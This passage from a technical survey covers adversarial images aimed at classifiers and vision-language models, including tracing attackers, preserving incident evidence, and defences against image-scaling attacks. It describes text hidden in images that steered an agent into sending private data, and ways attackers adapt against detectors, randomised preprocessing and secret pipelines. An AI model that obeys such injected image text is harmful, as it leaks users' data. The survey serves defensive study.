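Tracing works much better if the seller of a model prepares for it. In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a seller who gives each customer a slightly different copy of the model. One customer uses their copy to compute an adversarial road sign, then places it where other customers' cars will pass.

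The seller adds a small network, called a tracer, to the classifier in each copy. The tracer is easy to mislead, so an attack on the copy tends to exploit it and leaves a recognisable pattern in the image. The seller later runs the image through every tracer and picks the tracer that most strongly favours the attacker's answer over the original answer. With five copies of a ResNet-18, this identified the right copy more than 97% of the time.

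*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) also traces an attack to one customer's copy of the model. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes a version in which each model contains a different secret key, and compares it to methods that identify which customer leaked a protected film or document.

These methods come closest to revealing who made an image, because the seller knows who received each copy, but someone else may have stolen the copy or used the customer's account. The methods also identify the copy the attacker used to compute the image, which may not be the one the attacker wanted to fool. They can't trace attackers who use open surrogate models, because anyone can download those models.

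### Motives and false trails

An attacker may want to spare a system because they own it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car maker that places adversarial objects on the road so that a rival's cars malfunction while its own drive normally. Shi and colleagues also name a competitor as a possible attacker, a service provider that makes a rival's safety filter reject harmless photographs. An attacker might also spare a system that they expect someone to use to check the image.

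A motive is weak evidence about who made an image. If an image misleads company A's model but not company B's, B may have made it to harm A, or someone else may have made it to get B blamed. Both would make the same image by the same computation, so its selectivity doesn't favor either explanation.

Forged watermarks pose a similar problem. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) considers an attacker who obtains one image carrying another user's hidden watermark and uses it to make new images that seem to come from that user. The watermark, which is meant to prove where an image came from, can then implicate the user in images they had nothing to do with.

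The person who uploads an adversarial image may be innocent too. In the attack that Shi and colleagues describe, the attacker posts altered landscapes and pet photographs on social media or image-sharing sites. Other people download them and use them in ordinary requests, so the service's logs record those users, not the attacker.

### Results that mislead an investigator

An investigator has to test an image on the system that went wrong, because a harmless answer from a second model is poor evidence that the image is harmless. Only 4.5% of the images aimed at GPT-4o made Claude 3.7 give the attacker's answer. If an investigator thought an image was equally likely to be clean or to be one of the images aimed at GPT-4o, a harmless answer from Claude would lower the chance that it was aimed at GPT-4o only from 50% to 49%.

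A copy of the image may also affect a model differently from the original. Messaging apps often recompress photographs, and a screenshot may change their size. Either change can remove a perturbation or make it take effect, as with the camouflaged images described earlier, which become misleading only after software shrinks or compresses them. An investigator who has only a copy may therefore mistake a harmful file for a harmless one, or the reverse.

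A failed replay doesn't prove that the original report was false, because the vendor may have changed the model, its preprocessing or an image library without announcing it. A service's operator or a regular tester can check for such changes by sending the same set of images at intervals. The coloured grids that Hu and colleagues used would work for this because a change in patch size or input size would move the drops in accuracy. Detecting a change of kernel would require other test patterns.

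### What to preserve after an incident

Much of the evidence disappears quickly, and the user and the service's operator each hold only part of it.

| Evidence | Why it matters | Who can save it |
|---|---|---|
| The original file, byte for byte, and a cryptographic hash | Shows whether later copies are identical | User |
| The app or program that sent the image, and its version | It may have resized or converted the image before uploading it | User |
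| The file that reached the service | Reveals any change made by the app | Operator |
| The exact model version, date and time | One product name can cover several versions | User and operator |
| The detail setting, and the choice made by "auto" | Different settings use different pipelines | User for the setting, operator for the choice |
| The prompt and every answer, including repeated attempts | Answers vary, and earlier messages can affect them | User and operator |
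| The preprocessed input | Shows exactly what the network received | Operator |

The preprocessed input is the most useful item for answering questions about the pipeline, because an investigator can compare it with the output of each candidate pipeline instead of guessing the kernel, padding or normalisation.

An operator could also record the network's internal activity. *NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual relations between the activity of different layers. Recording this activity slows the model down, so the paper recommends it mainly for offline audits and incident response. The detector has not been tested against attackers who try to fool both it and the model.

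## Defences and what they cost

Careful resizing can stop an attacker from hiding one picture inside another, and it has few drawbacks. It is much less effective against a faint perturbation, or against text that emerges whenever an image shrinks. Researchers have responded to those attacks by randomising the preprocessing or comparing several versions of each image, but both approaches have clear weaknesses. An operator can also limit the damage a misled model can do, which helps even when nobody knows how the attacker altered the image.

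### Resizing methods that use every pixel

Most image-scaling attacks work only if the scaling software ignores most of an image's pixels. Quiring and colleagues therefore set two requirements for a safe method. The kernel must be at least as wide as the distance between samples, so that it skips no pixels. It should also weight all the pixels it covers equally, so that no small group of them determines the result. The table gives the kernel widths, in source pixels, that they found in three libraries in 2020, where β is the downscaling ratio.

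| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area averaging | β | β | β |

Only area averaging, which takes the plain average of each block, meets both requirements. Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels weight pixels unequally, but the kernels overlap, so changing one source pixel affects several pixels of the smaller image. The attacker has to compensate for all of them.

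Quiring and colleagues then designed attacks for these safer methods. Against Pillow, they tried to keep the hidden picture invisible by changing two pixels freely and the rest by at most 10 brightness levels. This never worked with bilinear resizing. With bicubic resizing it worked for one of 120 image pairs, but the hidden picture was plainly visible at full size. Against area averaging, the attack always produced the hidden picture, but only by overwriting typically about half of the cover's pixels. The hidden picture showed through even when the attacker chose the cover that most resembled it.

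Averaging takes longer than nearest-neighbour sampling and can blur detail that the network needs. It also leaves the faint traces of the attack described earlier, which can still affect the network's output.

Averaging stops hidden content from appearing, but visible detail can still vanish because averaging has a null space too. Cakiroglu and colleagues, who built image pairs that become identical after preprocessing, found patterns that vanish under averaging, like the earlier (1, −1), at every ratio they could reproduce exactly, from 4/3 to 8. Lanczos resizing ruled out their construction at ratios up to about 3, but not at 6 or 8. None of the kernels they tested ruled it out at every ratio.

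### Repairing the pixels before resizing

Some operators can't change the resizing method, perhaps because the network was trained on images resized in a particular way. For them, Quiring and colleagues propose cleaning the image before resizing it. Their selective median filter finds the pixels that the resizing step will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours. It takes this median over a window 2β pixels wide and high, leaving out any other pixels that the resizing step will use.

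With nearest-neighbour sampling at a ratio of 4, the window is 8 × 8 pixels. About four of its 64 pixels affect the resized image, and the median is taken over the other 60. An ordinary image-scaling attack hardly changes those 60, so the median roughly restores the original content. An attacker would have to change about 30 of them to control the median.

A second version picks one neighbour at random instead of calculating the median, which is faster but less accurate:

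| | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images on which the original prediction returned | 99.6–100% | 88.1–97.7% |
| Unaltered images that kept their prediction | 98.9–99.6% | 89.1–98.0% |

With either filter, no existing attack image made the classifier give the attacker's answer. An attacker who knew about the median filter had to change about 40% of the pixels in each window before the attack began to work, and even changing 20% left obvious marks. The median filter's running time grows with the square of the ratio, but both filters took just over a tenth of the time of a pass through the classifier VGG19.

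*Decamouflage* (2020) proposes detecting attacks instead of reconstructing images, because reconstruction degrades them. Quiring and colleagues had argued against relying on detection, because a system then has to decide what to do with the images it rejects. The options depend on the product. A photo-sharing site can refuse a file, which isn't possible for a car processing images from its own camera.

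An attacker can hide a faint adversarial perturbation rather than the whole picture that both sides of this argument assume. When Gao and colleagues did this, their attack still worked through most of the defences they tested. The attacker only has to change the repaired pixels slightly, in a direction that the network responds to. Robust resizing therefore protects the resizing step but leaves the network as easy to mislead as before.

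### Random resizing and padding

An attacker who fits a perturbation to one pipeline may fail if the pipeline changes with every request. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each 299-pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel black frame. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. The defence requires no retraining, and the four classifiers they tested still labelled 97.3% to 99.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 100% without it.

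The tests of the defence used a one-step attack and two attacks that refine the perturbation over many steps. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier, Inception-v3. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and tried to defeat 21 fixed combinations of size and position at once.

| Attack | No defence | Defence unknown to the attacker | Attacker plans for 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
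| FGSM, one step, changes up to 10 levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool, many steps | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, many steps | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

The many-step attacks failed so badly because they fit the perturbation closely to one input. In a separate test, enlarging the image by a single pixel raised accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. The cruder one-step attack remained much more effective after resizing. Combined with a network trained on adversarial images, the defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition that tested each entry against 156 attacks.

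Xie and colleagues considered the strongest possible attack, one that plans for all 12,528 versions, too expensive to compute. But an attacker doesn't need all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from the conference where Xie and colleagues presented theirs, and found that seven worked mainly by giving attackers unusable gradients. Random preprocessing does this by making the gradient different each time. The remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over n random draws r₁, …, rₙ at every step:

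$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_r\,\ell\big(F(\pi_r(x+\delta)),t\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(F(\pi_{r_j}(x+\delta)),t\big).$$

Here π_r is the pipeline with random choice r, and t is the answer the attacker wants. Drawing new random choices at each step keeps the perturbation from fitting a fixed set such as the 21 combinations, but each step takes n times as much computation. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) concludes from earlier work that randomised defences help against attackers with limited knowledge of the system but fail against those with full knowledge.

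Measuring the remaining protection is difficult. *Stochastic Security* (2020) notes that researchers typically test a randomised defence with about 10 to 30 random draws, which may be too few to estimate its average output. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that a popular list of five warning signs misses some defences that merely hide their gradients.

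Repeated requests weaken the protection as well. If an image misleads a randomised system on 30% of draws, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator can prevent this by averaging the model's answer over many draws, but that multiplies the computation and gives the attacker a nearly fixed system to study.

Random resizing may also reduce a vision-language model's accuracy more than a classifier's. Earlier experiments showed that a one-pixel change in size can switch such a model's answer from right to wrong, and that text recognition can depend on how the letters line up with the patches. The small loss that Xie and colleagues measured applies to classifiers that name the main object in a photograph.

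### Whether randomness stops selective attacks

A selective attack has to mislead one pipeline and leave another's answer unchanged, so randomised preprocessing could interfere with it in two ways. No published study seems to have tested this. Hu and colleagues recommend randomised preprocessing but did not try it against their own selective images.

Random resizing makes exact cancellation harder. Suppose the spared system shrinks a 1024 × 1024 image to about 512 pixels per side, choosing the exact size at random. To vanish at any one size, a perturbation must satisfy roughly 262,000 conditions per colour channel, a quarter of the number of values in each channel of the original image. A handful of sizes could therefore leave no perturbation that vanishes at all of them. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that random resizing can also move a pipeline away from the whole-number scaling ratios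 that their bicubic patterns depend on.

Approximate cancellation is still possible. Resizing software with wide kernels removes very fine detail at all of these sizes, so a pattern made of such detail would reach the spared system only faintly. The attacker can also succeed without cancellation, as in the camera experiments, where the attack spared three image processors at once. An attacker could similarly average over the random versions of a pipeline.

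Work on protecting photographs from AI editing shows how an attacker might fool the target model. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) describes SRIM, a method that adds a perturbation meant to make editing software fail at any image size it might use. For a 12-megapixel photograph, SRIM covers six sizes, each 1.4 times the last, and varies the kernel at random. It uses most of its steps on the sizes where the perturbation is currently weakest. However, SRIM doesn't have to spare any system, and that part of the attack remains untested.

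If two systems run the same network and draw their preprocessing from the same random distribution, their average behaviour on any image is identical, so an attacker has no lasting difference to exploit. The more their ranges of random image sizes overlap, the closer two systems come to this. Operators who want to prevent selective attacks would therefore gain more from similar ranges than from different ones. If the networks themselves differ, an attacker could still exploit that difference.

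### Comparing several views of one image

Instead of trying to repair an image, a system can look at it in several ways and check whether the answers agree. Feature squeezing, a method from 2018, runs a classifier on the image and on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer brightness levels. With p for the classifier's list of probabilities and d for the simplifying step, it rejects the image if

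$$\|p(x)-p(d(x))\|_1>\tau .$$

The left side adds up the changes in all the probabilities, and the operator sets the threshold τ using clean images. Simplification is meant to destroy a fragile perturbation but leave an ordinary photograph recognisable.

Early detectors of image-scaling attacks compared images rather than model predictions. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes one that shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original, and another that compares the distribution of brightness before and after scaling.

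ScaleGuard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues propose, applies the principle to hidden text. It makes one view of the image at 512 × 512 pixels and nine smaller ones, one for each combination of three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) and three kernels (area, bicubic and Lanczos). It then asks a VLM to read the text in each view, and rejects the image if text that is missing from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. Zhao and colleagues tested ScaleGuard on the kind of textured scenes they had built for their attack.

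The researchers first tried five general-purpose steps: area resampling, median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking. The attack succeeded on 67% to 69% of images with these steps and 68% without them. This isn't surprising, since all five preserve the large light and dark areas that form the letters.

ScaleGuard did much better:

| | Ordinary attack | Attack adapted to ScaleGuard |
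|---|---|---|
| Attack images | 70 | 40 |
| Success without ScaleGuard | 61.4% | 42.5% |
| Success with ScaleGuard | 24.3% | 15.0% |
| Attack images rejected | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Clean images rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |

To adapt the attack, the researchers retrained their image generator once on eight images that ScaleGuard had missed. This made the images harder to detect, but it also seems to have made them less effective. The adapted attack succeeded less often against ScaleGuard than the ordinary one, although the two tests used different images. A real attacker could retrain many times and keep only images that both worked and escaped detection, so this test is weak evidence that ScaleGuard would withstand a determined attacker.

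The test also used only 70 clean images, so finding no false alarms is consistent with an actual rate as high as 4.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that receives a million clean images a day would reject 42,000 of them. Each check needs ten views, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay this causes. The detector checks only for text, so it would miss a photograph altered to resemble a bowl of lemons.

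In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) also argue that preprocessing can detect attacks it can't undo. They tested six filters on three classifiers, two of which suit small devices such as cameras. After the one-step attack FGSM, the best filter restored the right answer on 52.2% of images for ResNet-50, 26.0% for MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNetB0.

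The study proposes using the same filters to detect adversarial images, as feature squeezing does, because they often change EfficientNetB0's answer on clean images but seldom correct it on adversarial ones. This evidence counts against the proposal, because a detector that rejects images whose answers change works only if filtering changes the adversarial answers and leaves the clean ones alone. One median filter lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 55.2%, so the detector would reject at least 44.8% of them. The study did not measure how often filtering changed an adversarial image's answer to a different wrong one, and it tested neither the detector nor an attacker who knew about it.

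The results for EfficientNetB0 may also contain an error. On the scale that Mukta and colleagues state, the weakest perturbation changes each value by about 0.13 of a brightness level. Reducing an image to 16 levels should erase nearly all of that, so the network should classify clean and altered images about equally well. Instead, it classified 57.0% of the clean images correctly and only 0.2% of the altered ones. The measured difference between images also stayed constant for this network at every perturbation size. A mistake in scaling the images would explain both results.

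### Measures in the product

An operator can remove the resizing step and limit the dimensions of uploads instead, as Trail of Bits recommends. Trail of Bits advises against searching for the least vulnerable resizing method, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommend area averaging. The two recommendations address different attacks. Area averaging stops attacks that rely on skipped pixels, but it hardly affected the letters hidden in textured scenes.

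Keeping the full image requires much more processing. Under OpenAI's published rules, GPT-6 Astra covers a 4000 × 3000 phone photograph with 11,750 squares at its default setting, about 61 times as many as the 192 it uses at low detail. A strict upload limit avoids the extra processing but moves the problem to users, who will shrink their photographs with whatever software they have. They can at least look at the smaller copy before sending it.

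If the software does transform the image, Trail of Bits recommends showing users the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. A preview would expose a hidden picture or hidden text, but not a faint perturbation, because the image would still look like an ordinary photograph. Previews also don't help in automated systems, where nobody looks at them. The preview has to come from the same resizing step that feeds the model, because a thumbnail made by the browser may look different.

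The strongest defence, according to Trail of Bits, is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action, such as sending private data. The Gemini CLI attack succeeded because this step was missing. The check comes after the model has read the image and doesn't depend on the kernel, the image size or the type of perturbation, so an attacker can't avoid it by changing them.

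Each confirmation request interrupts the user, and people who see too many start to approve them without reading. An operator can reduce this problem by asking only about actions that are hard to undo or that send data elsewhere. Confirmation doesn't help when the wrong answer does the harm directly, as when a model misreads a medical scan or a filter blocks a harmless photograph.

### The input of a second model

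Many services use another model to check images before the main model answers. Both models should receive the same preprocessed input. If they prepare the file differently, the check applies to a different picture from the one the main model receives. The service can decode and resize the image once, then pass the resulting array to both models.

Sharing one pixel array between the main model and the checker removes every difference that arises in decoding, resizing, padding and cropping. Each network can still apply its own normalisation, which discards nothing. The drawback is that the checker has to accept the main model's image size, which rules out a small checker that must shrink the array first. The networks themselves also still differ, so the checker may misclassify the shared array.

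An operator could instead run a second model with a different pipeline and treat any disagreement as an alarm. This should work well against selective images, because they are designed to make models disagree. The success rates that Hu and colleagues report for images aimed at GPT-4o imply that at least 94% of the images that misled GPT-4o did not produce the same answer in Claude 3.7.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the two models disagree on 5% of clean images and one upload in 10,000 is an attack. The operator would then investigate about 500 harmless images for every real attack. Comparing free-text answers adds errors, because one model may output "a boat" and the other "a red ferry". Every image also needs a second query. An attacker who knows about the alarm would try to mislead both models, and the printed patches that hid a person from all six cameras suggest that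 differences in preprocessing alone would not prevent this.

A service can use both arrangements. A model that decides whether an image is acceptable needs the shared input, while one that only looks for discrepancies benefits from a different input, as long as the operator never treats agreement between the models as proof that an image is safe. ScaleGuard uses one network for all ten views, which avoids false alarms caused by differences between networks.

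### Keeping the preprocessing secret

*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes hiding the preprocessing, which is the model's first layer, behind obfuscated logic. Users can have different keys for different preprocessing functions. The paper argues that attackers can't compute a gradient through this layer or imitate it if they can't inspect or query it.

That argument doesn't fit a public service, which has to answer queries. Probing a commercial VLM for its patch size and input size can cost just tens to a few hundred dollars. If the vendor changed a secret setting every month, an attacker would only have to spend that much again each month. Vendors also publish many of the dimensions, because developers need them to predict prices and to locate objects in an image.

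Keeping the preprocessing pipeline secret protects little, even before attackers start probing it. The ordinary attack by Hu and colleagues misled GPT-4o on most images without modelling its pipeline, and the selective attack raised the success rate by only eight points. Secrecy could therefore have prevented at most that gain. It might do more to prevent selectivity, since an attacker who doesn't know the spared system's resizing kernel can't cancel a perturbation exactly. But the penalty method needs only a good imitation of the pipeline, and the most common resizing libraries offer few methods to try.

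If a setting is chosen at random for each request, an attacker can't learn it in advance, as they could with a fixed secret setting. Hu and colleagues suggest two more ways to hinder probing. The network could use convolutional layers to make its patches overlap, so that edges can't fall neatly between them. The service could also limit the kind of queries that probing needs, such as thousands of nearly identical coloured grids. They tested neither defence, and an attacker could get around the query limit by using many accounts.

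Keeping the preprocessing secret also hinders the people who defend these systems. Without the kernel and the resizing rule, an outside tester can't reproduce what the model received, and an investigator can't tell whether an image failed because of its perturbation or because of an unannounced software change. An attacker who needs only one working image can still find it by trial and error.
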